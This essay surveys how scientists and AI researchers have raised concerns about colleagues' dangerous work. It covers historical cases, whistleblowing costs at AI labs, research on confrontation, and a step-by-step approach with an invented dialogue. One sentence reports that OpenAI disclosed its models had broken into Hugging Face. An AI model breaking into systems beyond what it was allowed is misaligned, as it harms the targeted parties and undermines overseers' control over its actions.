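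The public record of the conversations that changed Adamala's mind is much less detailed than Berg's account of his. She heard the concern from several people, rather than as an accusation from one colleague, and some of them knew things about the hazard that she did not. She also helped work out how serious it was. Since then, she has argued against her former goal in interviews such as The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life*.

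### Comparing the requests

| | Berg | Joliot | He | Adamala |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Request** | Keep a tumour virus out of gut bacteria | Wait for a cable, then delay printing | Don't go ahead, and consult senior colleagues | Don't build a mirror cell |
| **Speaker** | A younger scientist he knew well | A jobless refugee, then a colleague's friend | Established scientists, one with a Nobel Prize | Scientists from several fields |
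| **Cost of complying** | One experiment | Credit and perhaps funding | The chance to be first | A distant goal |
| **Rivals** | Few at first | One, though he feared many | Little known | Few, none close |
| **After a refusal** | More phone calls | Columbia published too | Nothing until the news came out | Nobody in the group held out |

A clear request wasn't enough. Szilard's first letter was so vague that the French reasonably did nothing, but Weisskopf's cable was clear, addressed the problem of credit, and still failed. Porteus also told He Jiankui clearly that he disapproved, but He went ahead.

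What scientists heard from other people after a warning seems to have mattered more than the standing of the person who gave it. Pollack was junior to Berg but had more effect on him than a Nobel laureate had on He Jiankui. Berg then went to Lederberg, who was cautious, and Adamala heard the same concern from several people. Joliot got a letter from Fermi that ignored the issue, and Deem apparently encouraged He Jiankui. It is easy to find such a pattern in four cases whose outcomes are already known, but it suggests that a speaker should think about whom the colleague will ask next.

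These cases can't separate the effect of how much the scientists had to give up from the effect of competition, because both pushed them in the same direction. Berg and Adamala could each give up one aim and still have plenty to work on. Joliot's team thought they would lose the credit and the money for their next project if they stayed silent, and they expected others to publish anyway. Berg's hesitation shows that scientists may need a slight push from circumstances to make even a small sacrifice.

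The two efforts that restrained a whole field both relied on more than conversation. In 1940, journal editors could hold back papers. After Asilomar, the NIH, which funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, could withhold grants from people who broke its guidelines. When He Jiankui ignored his critics, by contrast, none of them did anything that would have stopped him.

### Where AI differs

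Pollack made his call before there was much money in genetic engineering. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company based on recombinant DNA, in 1976, a year after Asilomar. Capabilities researchers mostly hear objections after their employers have started selling AI systems and promised investors better ones. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, 2,500 times Adamala's grant. A public funder can't discipline a company with that much backing by refusing it a grant.

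AI researchers are also usually asked to give up more. Berg could postpone one experiment and stay a leading biochemist, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1980. Training stronger models is the whole job of someone on a pretraining team, so giving it up means changing teams or employers.

AI research also has more competitors. Berg's pause delayed the work by less than two years, although people had thought his laboratory was the only one able to do it. Several companies in more than one country already train frontier models, and they can see each other's products. Joliot wrongly thought that rivals everywhere were close behind him, but an AI researcher who says so is often right. One person who stops therefore delays the work much less than Berg did, and an agreement would have to include far more people than Szilard's.

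The biologists of 1974 disagreed about how dangerous their experiments were, but to justify a short pause they only needed to agree that nobody had checked and that the pause would let them check. They could then weaken the bacteria and measure how well the weakened strains survived. AI researchers have no comparable way to test what a system able to overpower people would do, and their estimates of the danger in AI Impacts' survey differ widely.

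However, scientists sometimes agree about a hazard even when it is uncertain. Scientists who had wanted to build a mirror bacterium gave up that goal because of an argument that it could be dangerous, though nobody has seen one infect anything. They could also keep most of the benefits, because useful mirror molecules can be made without a living mirror cell. But capabilities researchers who expect AI to cure diseases generally think those cures depend on the stronger models that objectors don't want them to build.

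## What speaking up costs each side

Robert Pollack could telephone Paul Berg at little risk to himself, but he never sent his letter to the journals because he feared the director of his laboratory. Similarly, an AI researcher who tells a colleague over lunch may lose a friendship, while one who tells the public can lose a job or a fortune. Nearly all the well-documented cases are public ones, so they show the upper end of the risk.

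### Timnit Gebru's paper on language models

In 2020, Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. She, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), about the harms of ever larger language models. They argued that training these models uses a lot of energy, that the training text is too large for anyone to check properly for prejudice, and that fluent output misleads people into thinking a mind is behind it. Google was building such models into its search engine.

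Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. She replied that she would remove her name if they told her who had objected and why, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal group for women at Google's AI division that their work on diversity was achieving nothing. On 2 December, a manager replied that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited her message to the group.

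Gebru says Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had resigned. He also said she submitted the paper a day before its deadline instead of two weeks, and that it left out research on making models more efficient and less biased. Some of her colleagues disputed this, saying Google often approved papers within a day and reviewers normally looked for company secrets, not gaps in the literature.

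More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest over Timnit Gebru's departure. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the departure had raised among staff, but didn't say that Google had fired her. In February 2021, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The Verge later reported that strangers had harassed Gebru online for months.

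Gebru sent the group email in the same week, so it is impossible to say how much of her punishment was for the paper. But the punishment came from managers protecting a product, while many fellow researchers took her side. A year later she founded her own research institute, which a less famous researcher might not have been able to do.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose the shares they had already earned. For many employees, these shares were worth far more than their salary.

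Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left the company. He said the shares he risked losing made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and the New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million.

Sam Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. The signature doesn't prove he had read the clause, but it makes his explanation harder to accept. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo apparently kept his shares.

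The threat was worse than what happened to him, but it may still have worked on others, and nobody knows how many signed the agreement and kept quiet. It silenced the people whose criticism would have been hardest to dismiss, because former team members know what the work involves.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements to suppress criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

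Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed openly but said he had no complaint about his employer. Having no such complaint must have made signing easier.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

While Jacob Coxon was at OpenAI, a friend told him that pretraining could be dangerous for the world and tried to persuade him to do something else, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon stayed in pretraining, but later made the same criticism himself.

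Coxon moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he took his concerns to his managers there and considered a safety job, but felt that even this would be "complicit in the race". Kokotajlo told him that leaving was the right decision.

On 8 September, Coxon announced that he had resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry altogether, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had a financial reason to hope nobody would slow the industry down.

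Jacob Coxon's employer, Anthropic, reacted very differently than Google did in 2020. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

This may be because Coxon had already left, Anthropic's leaders had been warning about extinction for years, and his criticism was fairly gentle in some respects. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that he found the company's safety efforts sincere. Someone who criticises an employer that denies the danger can expect a worse reception.

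The attacks on Coxon came from outside. Some AI enthusiasts described his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies, according to a Hindustan Times profile. In the profile, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Groups that had long warned about AI spread his statement quickly, but that doesn't show they planned his resignation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

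Coxon later testified before the New York City Council on 5 October. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that several current and former employees of AI companies have voiced similar concerns since he resigned. It is hard to say whether he made speaking up easier for them, because that summer's cyberattacks had also alarmed many of them.

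### What the law protects

Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower", since he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. The legal definition mostly supports him. Traditional whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and training a more capable model is usually legal. *A Right to Warn* gives this gap in legal protection as the main reason for seeking promises from the companies.

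California has since closed part of the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously.

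But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude someone who works on pretraining. It also protects only reports to certain people, such as the state's attorney general, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, so it doesn't protect an employee who tells an ordinary coworker that their work is dangerous.

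Since August 2026, European Union rules against retaliation have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationally, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. New York City is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines it recovers from AI companies, according to *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI* (Cattan and Nahmias, 2026).

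No law can stop colleagues from leaving someone out of dinners and projects, and people may fear this most. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, mostly in fields such as finance and consulting, for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Their most common reason was that others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer, which would damage their relationships.

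### Engineers who could not afford to object

Gebru, Kokotajlo and Coxon could all find other work. To learn what happens to less prominent people, David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who develop software and interviewed 21, across five continents, for *It's about power* (2023). They asked participants what had troubled them in their own work, what they had done about it, and what happened as a result, rather than giving them a list of ethical principles.

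The concerns ranged from bugs that might hurt someone to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, advertising and privacy. Some participants proposed a technical fix or complained to a manager, while others refused a task or quit. They were most likely to succeed when the problem was narrow and their employer could fix it without losing money. An objection to frontier capabilities research is the opposite case, because no technical fix would satisfy the objector and the company's income depends on the work.

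Many participants could easily see that something was wrong but lacked the power to change it. Some needed the salary. Others needed an employer to sponsor their visa, so losing the job could mean leaving the country. Company incentives also worked against them, since managers reward people for shipping products. Widder and colleagues concluded that training engineers to notice ethical problems isn't enough, and that they need collective power to act on them.

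The participants were not a random sample, and people with an experience to report were probably more likely to take part. Few would have worked at frontier laboratories, where salaries are far higher. Well-paid researchers can save enough to quit, but many at these laboratories come from abroad and may have the same visa problem.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study of alleged frauds at large American companies by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, gives an idea of how badly speaking up can go. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person said they had been fired, had left under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These cases became public scandals, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to employees who raise a concern quietly, and weaker evidence of what follows a remark to a friend. But people who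 have read about such cases may think of them before they speak.

### What it is like to be accused

Coxon's announcement also affected the colleagues he left behind. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But he also said in the same series of posts, published in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. These statements can't both be true of everyone who builds AI, and answers to AI Impacts' surveys vary too widely to support the first. A researcher who puts the danger at 1% now has to explain to relatives why they are knowingly building something that might kill them.

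Coxon also wrote that senior people privately admit fears that they tone down for the press. If so, the public has a strong interest in knowing. But colleagues who confided in him may now be more careful about whom they talk to, which would make honest conversations inside the companies rarer.

He did leave his colleagues a way to respond. In the Turkish version, he asks laboratory researchers to imagine what the next few years will feel like, and to consider whether they want to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind. He asks whether they should carry on quietly because it is happening anyway, or demand different conditions now. He was asking less of them than he had asked of himself. He had also done the same work for three years, so he could hardly claim to be a better person than they were.

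Critics can also accuse people of work they don't do. The critic who attacked Eevee at a party for "working on AI" made this mistake, and Geoffrey Miller does it deliberately when he dismisses all safety research at the companies as public relations. The accused person learns that the critic hasn't bothered to find out what they do, and has good reason to discount the critic's next warning too.

Lost friendships are much harder to document. A few people on the Effective Altruism Forum said they would avoid capabilities researchers or respect them less, and Boaz Barak was plainly hurt by comparisons with Nazis. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether friends have dropped them over their jobs, or whether losing friends made them reconsider. Coxon's friend challenged his work directly, and a reporter still described the two as friends years later, but one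 case can't show what usually happens.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because it had heard that someone might want to hurt them. WIRED reported that its security staff also advised people to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with the company's logo. The suspect had belonged to Stop AI, a group that protests the development of superintelligence. Stop AI said it had expelled him and warned the police and OpenAI because he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. No attack on the staff followed.

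In the second case, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and set fire to a gate. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas with trying to kill Altman and a security guard. Less than an hour after the fire, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured.

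Police say the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home carried a document about humanity's "impending extinction". Henrys reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* that, according to the Justice Department, the document called for crimes against AI executives and investors. These are allegations, and the case was still at an early stage in July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the man's mental health had come out in court.

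Prominent critics of the AI companies immediately condemned the Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, said the suspect had played no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Altman published a photograph of his family, hoping to deter another attacker. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he acknowledged that fear of AI is justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

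The attack counts against Miller's plan for a carefully measured public stigma, because a speaker who addresses millions of strangers can't control how the most unstable of them will react. But it isn't known what turned the suspect towards violence, if the allegations are true, so nobody can fairly blame a particular critic or argument. Nor would it make sense to stop saying that AI might cause extinction, since people who run the laboratories say it too.

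A private conversation carries no such risk, but someone who has had to hide a company badge on the way home may still react badly to hearing, even from a friend, that their work could kill people.

### Signing together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and passed 1,200 soon afterwards. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools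 needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Such tools might include ways to check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement, though the statement does not give details.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Barak. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately reply.

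Only two years earlier, every current OpenAI employee who signed *A Right to Warn* had done so anonymously. Part of the change is due to the number of people signing. Suppose a company is willing to lose ten people over a letter and picks them at random. If 13 employees sign, each has a 77% chance of losing their job. If 1,000 sign, the chance is 1%. A real company would not choose at random, and junior staff might worry that it would choose them, but it can hardly punish a junior engineer for signing the same sentence as its chief scientist.

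A joint statement also shows people what their colleagues think. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Many employees may privately want a way to slow down but believe that few others do, and a public list of names corrects that belief.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small change in one person's willingness to act can greatly change how many people act. In an example adapted from his, one of 100 employees will sign a statement alone, another will sign once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, until everyone has signed. If the second employee instead waits for two signatures, only one person signs, although opinion in the two groups is almost identical. Many people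 may therefore agree with a statement that few have signed. Organisers can avoid this problem by collecting signatures in private and publishing them all at once, as the July statement's organisers evidently did with the first 1,134.

The request itself mattered at least as much. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing a particular view of the danger. Signatories did disagree with each other in the comments they left, several of which The Decoder quotes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly.

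There are other reasons why asking a government to act is easier than asking a colleague to stop. The signatories blame competition rather than accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A rule covering all frontier developers would bind the employer's rivals too, so the employer needn't fear falling behind. Signatories can also keep training models, whereas a colleague who agrees to stop has to find another job.

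In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

| | Project Maven letter (2018) | *A Right to Warn* (2024) | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Signatories at or soon after publication** | More than 3,000 | 13, six of them anonymous | 1,134 |
| **Addressed to** | Their own employer | AI companies | The US government |
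| **Request** | Drop a military contract | Let staff criticise without punishment | Help develop tools for slowing down |
| **Who would have to give something up at once** | Google | The companies | Nobody |
| **Response** | Google didn't renew the contract | OpenAI pointed to its hotline | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support |

The Maven letter shows that employees can get a company to stop a particular project. But Google could lose one fairly small contract and carry on as before, whereas a company that stopped frontier capabilities research would give up its main business.

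Employees gave up little by signing the July statement, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them would do. The statement's request can also go unanswered. In September, after Coxon resigned, President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail America needed. Still, the employees signed a claim that many companies would once have treated as disloyal, and a colleague who disagrees can now see whom to ask.

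### What silence costs

The harm that comes from speaking up is easier to see than the harm that comes from staying silent. Reporters can write about someone who loses a job for speaking up, but not about a conversation that never took place. If a researcher would have changed course after talking to a friend, and the friend says nothing, neither of them will know that the conversation would have mattered.

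Coxon's history gives some idea of what might be lost. His friend's argument seemed to fail, but over the following years he noticed when Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI's safety staff, and he went to Kokotajlo for advice before resigning. He has also said that he expected governments to slow things down if necessary, and that progress came faster than he anticipated. It would be a mistake to credit the friend with his resignation, but the conversation may have been more useful than its immediate result suggested.

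Silence can also change who stays at a company, as stigma might. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied members of an organisation can either leave or try to improve it. If worried employees can't speak up without damaging their careers, more of them will leave.

The harm from staying silent may be enormous if capabilities research is as dangerous as the objectors think, but it is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers. The drawbacks of speaking up fall on the speaker immediately, so objectors will probably keep quiet more often than they should, even by their own standards.

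The worst documented penalties followed public criticism of an employer. None of these cases involves someone who lost a job for privately telling a peer that their work might be harmful. This is weak evidence, because a manager can pass over an employee for promotion without it being reported. Still, it suggests that a dismissal like Gebru's is an unlikely result of talking to a friend, and that an awkward week or a somewhat cooler friendship is more realistic.

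The risk isn't the same for everyone. A junior researcher on a work visa who challenges a team leader may be risking the right to stay in the country. When a team leader challenges a junior researcher, most of the risk still falls on the junior researcher, who may wonder whether disagreeing will affect their next performance review.

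## How to raise the concern respectfully

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how AI researchers respond to being told that their work is harmful. The closest evidence comes from experiments on racism, meat-eating and politics, in which people learn or suspect that someone disapproves of them.

### Whether criticism changes behaviour

For *Standing Up for a Change* (2006), Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark had White students do a task online with a partner they believed was in another room. The students guessed something about each person from a photograph and a short description. A few descriptions were meant to invite a stereotyped guess. For example, "This person can be found behind bars", next to a photograph of a Black man, could describe a criminal or a bartender.

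The partner then objected to the students' stereotypical answers, either mildly, by suggesting that the student think about Black people in fairer ways, or harshly, by saying that the student sounded like a racist. Harsh criticism made students angrier and made them like the partner less. But according to *The Confronting Prejudiced Responses (CPR) Model* (2008), students who heard either version gave fewer stereotypical answers on a later task than students who heard no criticism or a complaint unrelated to prejudice, so they weren't just being careful because somebody had told them off.

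Monteith has written that people who confront others about bias become less popular, but that this doesn't interfere "in the least" with reducing bias. If the same is true of conversations about AI research, a colleague's irritation is poor evidence that the conversation failed.

Later studies mostly agree. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 91 results from 36 separate groups of participants. On average, confrontation reduced bias by 0.54 standard deviations, so a typical confronted person showed less bias than about 70% of people who weren't confronted. The results varied widely, though, and Wood and colleagues would expect a new study's effect to fall between −0.27, a slight backfire, and 1.34.

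Confronting people about prejudice had its largest effect on their use of stereotypes and no clear effect on the prejudiced beliefs they reported. The equivalent in AI might be a researcher who stops mentioning capabilities work in front of the critic but keeps doing it. Neither the style of the confrontation nor whether it was public or private made a detectable difference, although public confrontations had no clear effect when analyzed separately.

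Most of these studies measured bias within minutes. In one of the few field experiments Wood and colleagues found, Kevin Munger replied to Twitter users who had posted racial slurs, reminding them that such language hurts real people. Some used fewer slurs for several weeks, but the effect was gone after two months.

### Feeling judged

Vegetarians can annoy meat-eaters without saying anything. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2011), Minson and Monin asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more strongly students expected vegetarians to feel morally superior to meat-eaters, the more negative their words were (r = −0.52).

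In a second study, of 255 students, a random half answered questions about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, and the others rated vegetarians straight away. Those who had first thought about being judged rated vegetarians about a third of a standard deviation less favourably, even though no vegetarian had criticised them.

Meat-eaters overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, on a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), meat-eaters thought vegetarians would rate them at −1.14, but vegetarians rated them at −0.33.

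Minson and Monin also found a small, unexpected difference in attitudes to meat. Students who had just thought about being judged defended meat-eating a little more strongly than usual, unless they had first had a chance to rate vegetarians poorly. Perhaps people feel less need to argue against a view after criticising those who hold it. But even the students who had that chance supported meat-eating about as much as students who hadn't thought about being judged, so at best they were less defensive, but not persuaded.

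When a safety researcher turns down a job at an AI laboratory, a colleague who works there may assume that the researcher despises them, much as a meat-eater might assume of a vegetarian. If the researcher's actual view is milder, saying so is kinder than keeping quiet.

### Wording and stories

Some ways of disagreeing make people feel listened to. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that learned which words and phrases give that impression. Based on those findings, *Four Steps to Help People Feel Listened To* (Minson, 2023) recommends hedging claims, stressing areas of agreement, acknowledging the other person's view, and phrasing things positively instead of negatively.

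When government executives discussed contentious policies, they preferred as teammates and advisers the people whom the algorithm and their discussion partners rated as receptive. Executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict who was preferred, so a speaker who feels open-minded may not sound it. Without guidance, people who try to sound receptive often become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said. Yeomans and colleagues also taught writers a "receptiveness recipe", and readers found their messages more persuasive. As with the texts that Gates and Burns tested on AI researchers, this doesn't show that readers changed their minds. Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 over allegations of falsified data in four other papers, which she denies.

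In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2020) measured changes of mind outside the laboratory. In three experiments, 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven American locations about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, some canvassers only gave arguments, which had no effect. Others gave the same arguments and also told a story from their own life or someone else's, asked for the voter's story, and didn't judge the answer. These conversations made voters more accepting for at least four months.

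The effect was 0.08 standard deviations in two of the experiments and 0.04 in the other. With an effect of 0.08, a typical voter who had the conversation would be more accepting than about 53% of voters who hadn't, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect. That matters to a campaign that can reach a million people, but it is a small effect to expect from a hard conversation with one friend.

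In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) found evidence that favours hearing about the experience of someone in the group facing prejudice. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so someone worried about it has no comparable story to tell.

### How far this carries over to experts

Wood and colleagues describe a theory by Monteith and others that confrontation works only if the person accepts the criticism as valid. Researchers haven't tested this directly, but it would explain why confrontation works on students. A student who has just typed "criminal" can see the answer on the screen, and most students already think that racism is wrong. Kroeper points out in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire* that this matters because researchers have tested confrontation mainly where people share strong norms against prejudice. An AI researcher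 who puts the danger at 1% doesn't accept the criticism, and works among people who admire the research.

The students could also satisfy the critic by writing "bartender" next time, whereas a pretraining researcher would have to give up a job, and perhaps shares and a visa. It would be unrealistic to expect an effect of 0.54 from a conversation with the researcher.

Some of the findings depend less on the subject. There is no reason to think experts mind being called names less than students do, or are better at guessing what a critic thinks of them. The racism experiments also suggest that a speaker gains nothing by being harsh, even when the criticism is fair. But Kalla and Broockman's result about arguments probably applies poorly to researchers, who make arguments as part of their job and would find it odd if someone told them their work might kill people and offered only a personal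 story.

### A procedure

Nobody has tested the following steps together. Some rest on the experiments, some on cases such as Szilard's and He Jiankui's, and some on common sense.

1. **Learn what the person does.** Two people with the same job title may be speeding up the next model and fixing the payroll software. Read their papers, or ask. Laboratory staff often can't discuss details, and someone who presses them is asking them to break a contract. A careful person can also go on finding out more for months as a way of never raising the subject.

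2. **Ask how they see its effects.** They may have thought about it more than you have. Their answer also tells you whether you disagree about the size of the danger, the benefits, or what happens if they leave, so you don't spend an hour refuting something they don't believe. Don't keep asking once you have the answer, though. If you already hold a view, a long run of innocent questions starts to feel like a trap.

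3. **State your own belief and how confident you are.** "I think there's about a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and I'm fairly sure your work makes it more likely" separates two claims that your colleague may want to answer separately. Soares's warning about watered-down concerns applies here. If you hedge until you are saying that "some people have questions", you have misled your colleague, however receptive you sounded.

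4. **Name the work and not the character.** You know more about what your colleague does than about why. This won't always spare their feelings, because many researchers identify with their work. And if you do think less of them and they ask, you can't honestly say that you don't.

5. **Make one specific request that they could grant.** Szilard's first letter to Joliot asked for almost nothing and achieved nothing. You could ask a colleague to talk to someone who left, to look at one vacancy on a safety team, or to find out what their company would do if a model failed a safety test. But people who grant a small favour may feel that they have done their share. If what you really want is for them to resign, say so, and then ask for the smaller thing.

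6. **Invite the counter-argument, and say what would change your mind.** You are asking them to reconsider years of work, so you should be willing to reconsider an opinion. Pick something that could really happen. An expert may also out-argue you when you are right, and it is fair to say that you have no answer yet and would like a week to think.

7. **Accept a refusal.** The decision is theirs. Coxon stayed in pretraining after his friend objected, and resigned years later. Accepting a refusal doesn't oblige you to agree, or to stop saying in public what you think about AI. New evidence can justify raising the subject again, but your own continued unhappiness can't.

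8. **Decide beforehand what would justify going further.** Porteus might have raised the alarm about He Jiankui if he had settled in advance what he would do if he heard nothing more. "Further" could mean a manager, a regulator or a journalist. A colleague who carries on with legal work that you dislike hasn't given you grounds for any of these, but one who tells you that the company is hiding dangerous test results may have. If you might report what you hear, say so before your colleague starts confiding in you. And get legal advice first, since the protections for whistleblowers are narrow.

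### Friends, students, supervisors and strangers

If the researcher is a friend, you can raise the concern over several conversations. They will probably worry that the friendship depends on their answer, so it helps to tell them whether it does. If you have already stopped inviting them to things because of their job, it is best to start by telling them that.

A student who depends on you for a grade or a reference may agree too easily, or may drop a project they had good reasons to pursue. It helps to have the conversation well away from any assessment, and to introduce them to a good researcher who thinks you are wrong. The conversation is still worth having, because someone who hasn't yet chosen a field gives up much less by changing direction than someone with ten years in it. But because they haven't chosen yet, you could also end up attracting them to capabilities research, so it's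 better to spend more time on what safety researchers do than on how powerful AI is going to be.

When you raise the concern with a supervisor, you carry most of the risk, so it is safer to make the request about your own work. If you ask, "Could I move to the evaluation part of this project?", your supervisor can infer a good deal about your opinion, and the request is easy to grant. You can also ask what the group would do if the system turned out to be dangerous, which is an ordinary professional question. If your visa depends on the job, or your supervisor takes disagreement badly, it is better to find someone else who can raise the concern, or to wait until you have another offer.

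With a stranger at a conference, you have perhaps ten minutes and know almost nothing about them. That is enough time to ask about their work, give your view in a sentence or two, and offer to continue by email. Hobbhahn's advice to begin with a technical problem suits this setting well. A first meeting is far too early to ask someone to change jobs. It is best to talk in private, because a stranger answering in front of their co-authors will mostly be defending themselves to the co-authors.

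### A conversation about training efficiency

Tom and Lena, who are invented, were doctoral students together. Tom now works on making training more efficient at an AI lab, and Lena does safety research at a university. They have just had dinner.

> "What are you on now?" Lena asked. "Last time it was data."
>
> "Optimisers. We changed how the step size gets set in pretraining. On small runs it gets to the same loss with about 20% less compute."
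>
> "Does it hold up on big ones?"
>
> "We find out next month."

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model during training, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Any colleague would ask Lena's second question, and she wants to know the answer. The conversation could have ended here if Tom weren't allowed to talk about his work.

One respectful way to raise the concern is to ask researchers what they expect their work to lead to, and let them answer. In one example conversation, the questioner asks Tom whether people would use his technique to spend less or to train something bigger. Tom laughs and says they would obviously train something bigger. The questioner then asks what he thinks the overall effect is. Tom says it's good, because his cousin, a GP, would be drowning without these tools. He also thinks his work makes a difference of only about two months,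 since somebody else would find the same trick by spring.

A company that needs 20% less computing power for the same result can get 1.25 times as much out of its old budget, though people outside the field often take efficiency to mean saving electricity. If the effective size of the company's training runs grows fourfold a year, that increase is worth about two months of growth to the company, as Tom says. The company gains less if rivals were about to find the same method.

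Lena already knew the answer to her question about spending. If she had asked it in the wrong tone, it would have sounded like cross-examination, and Tom would have started to watch what he said.

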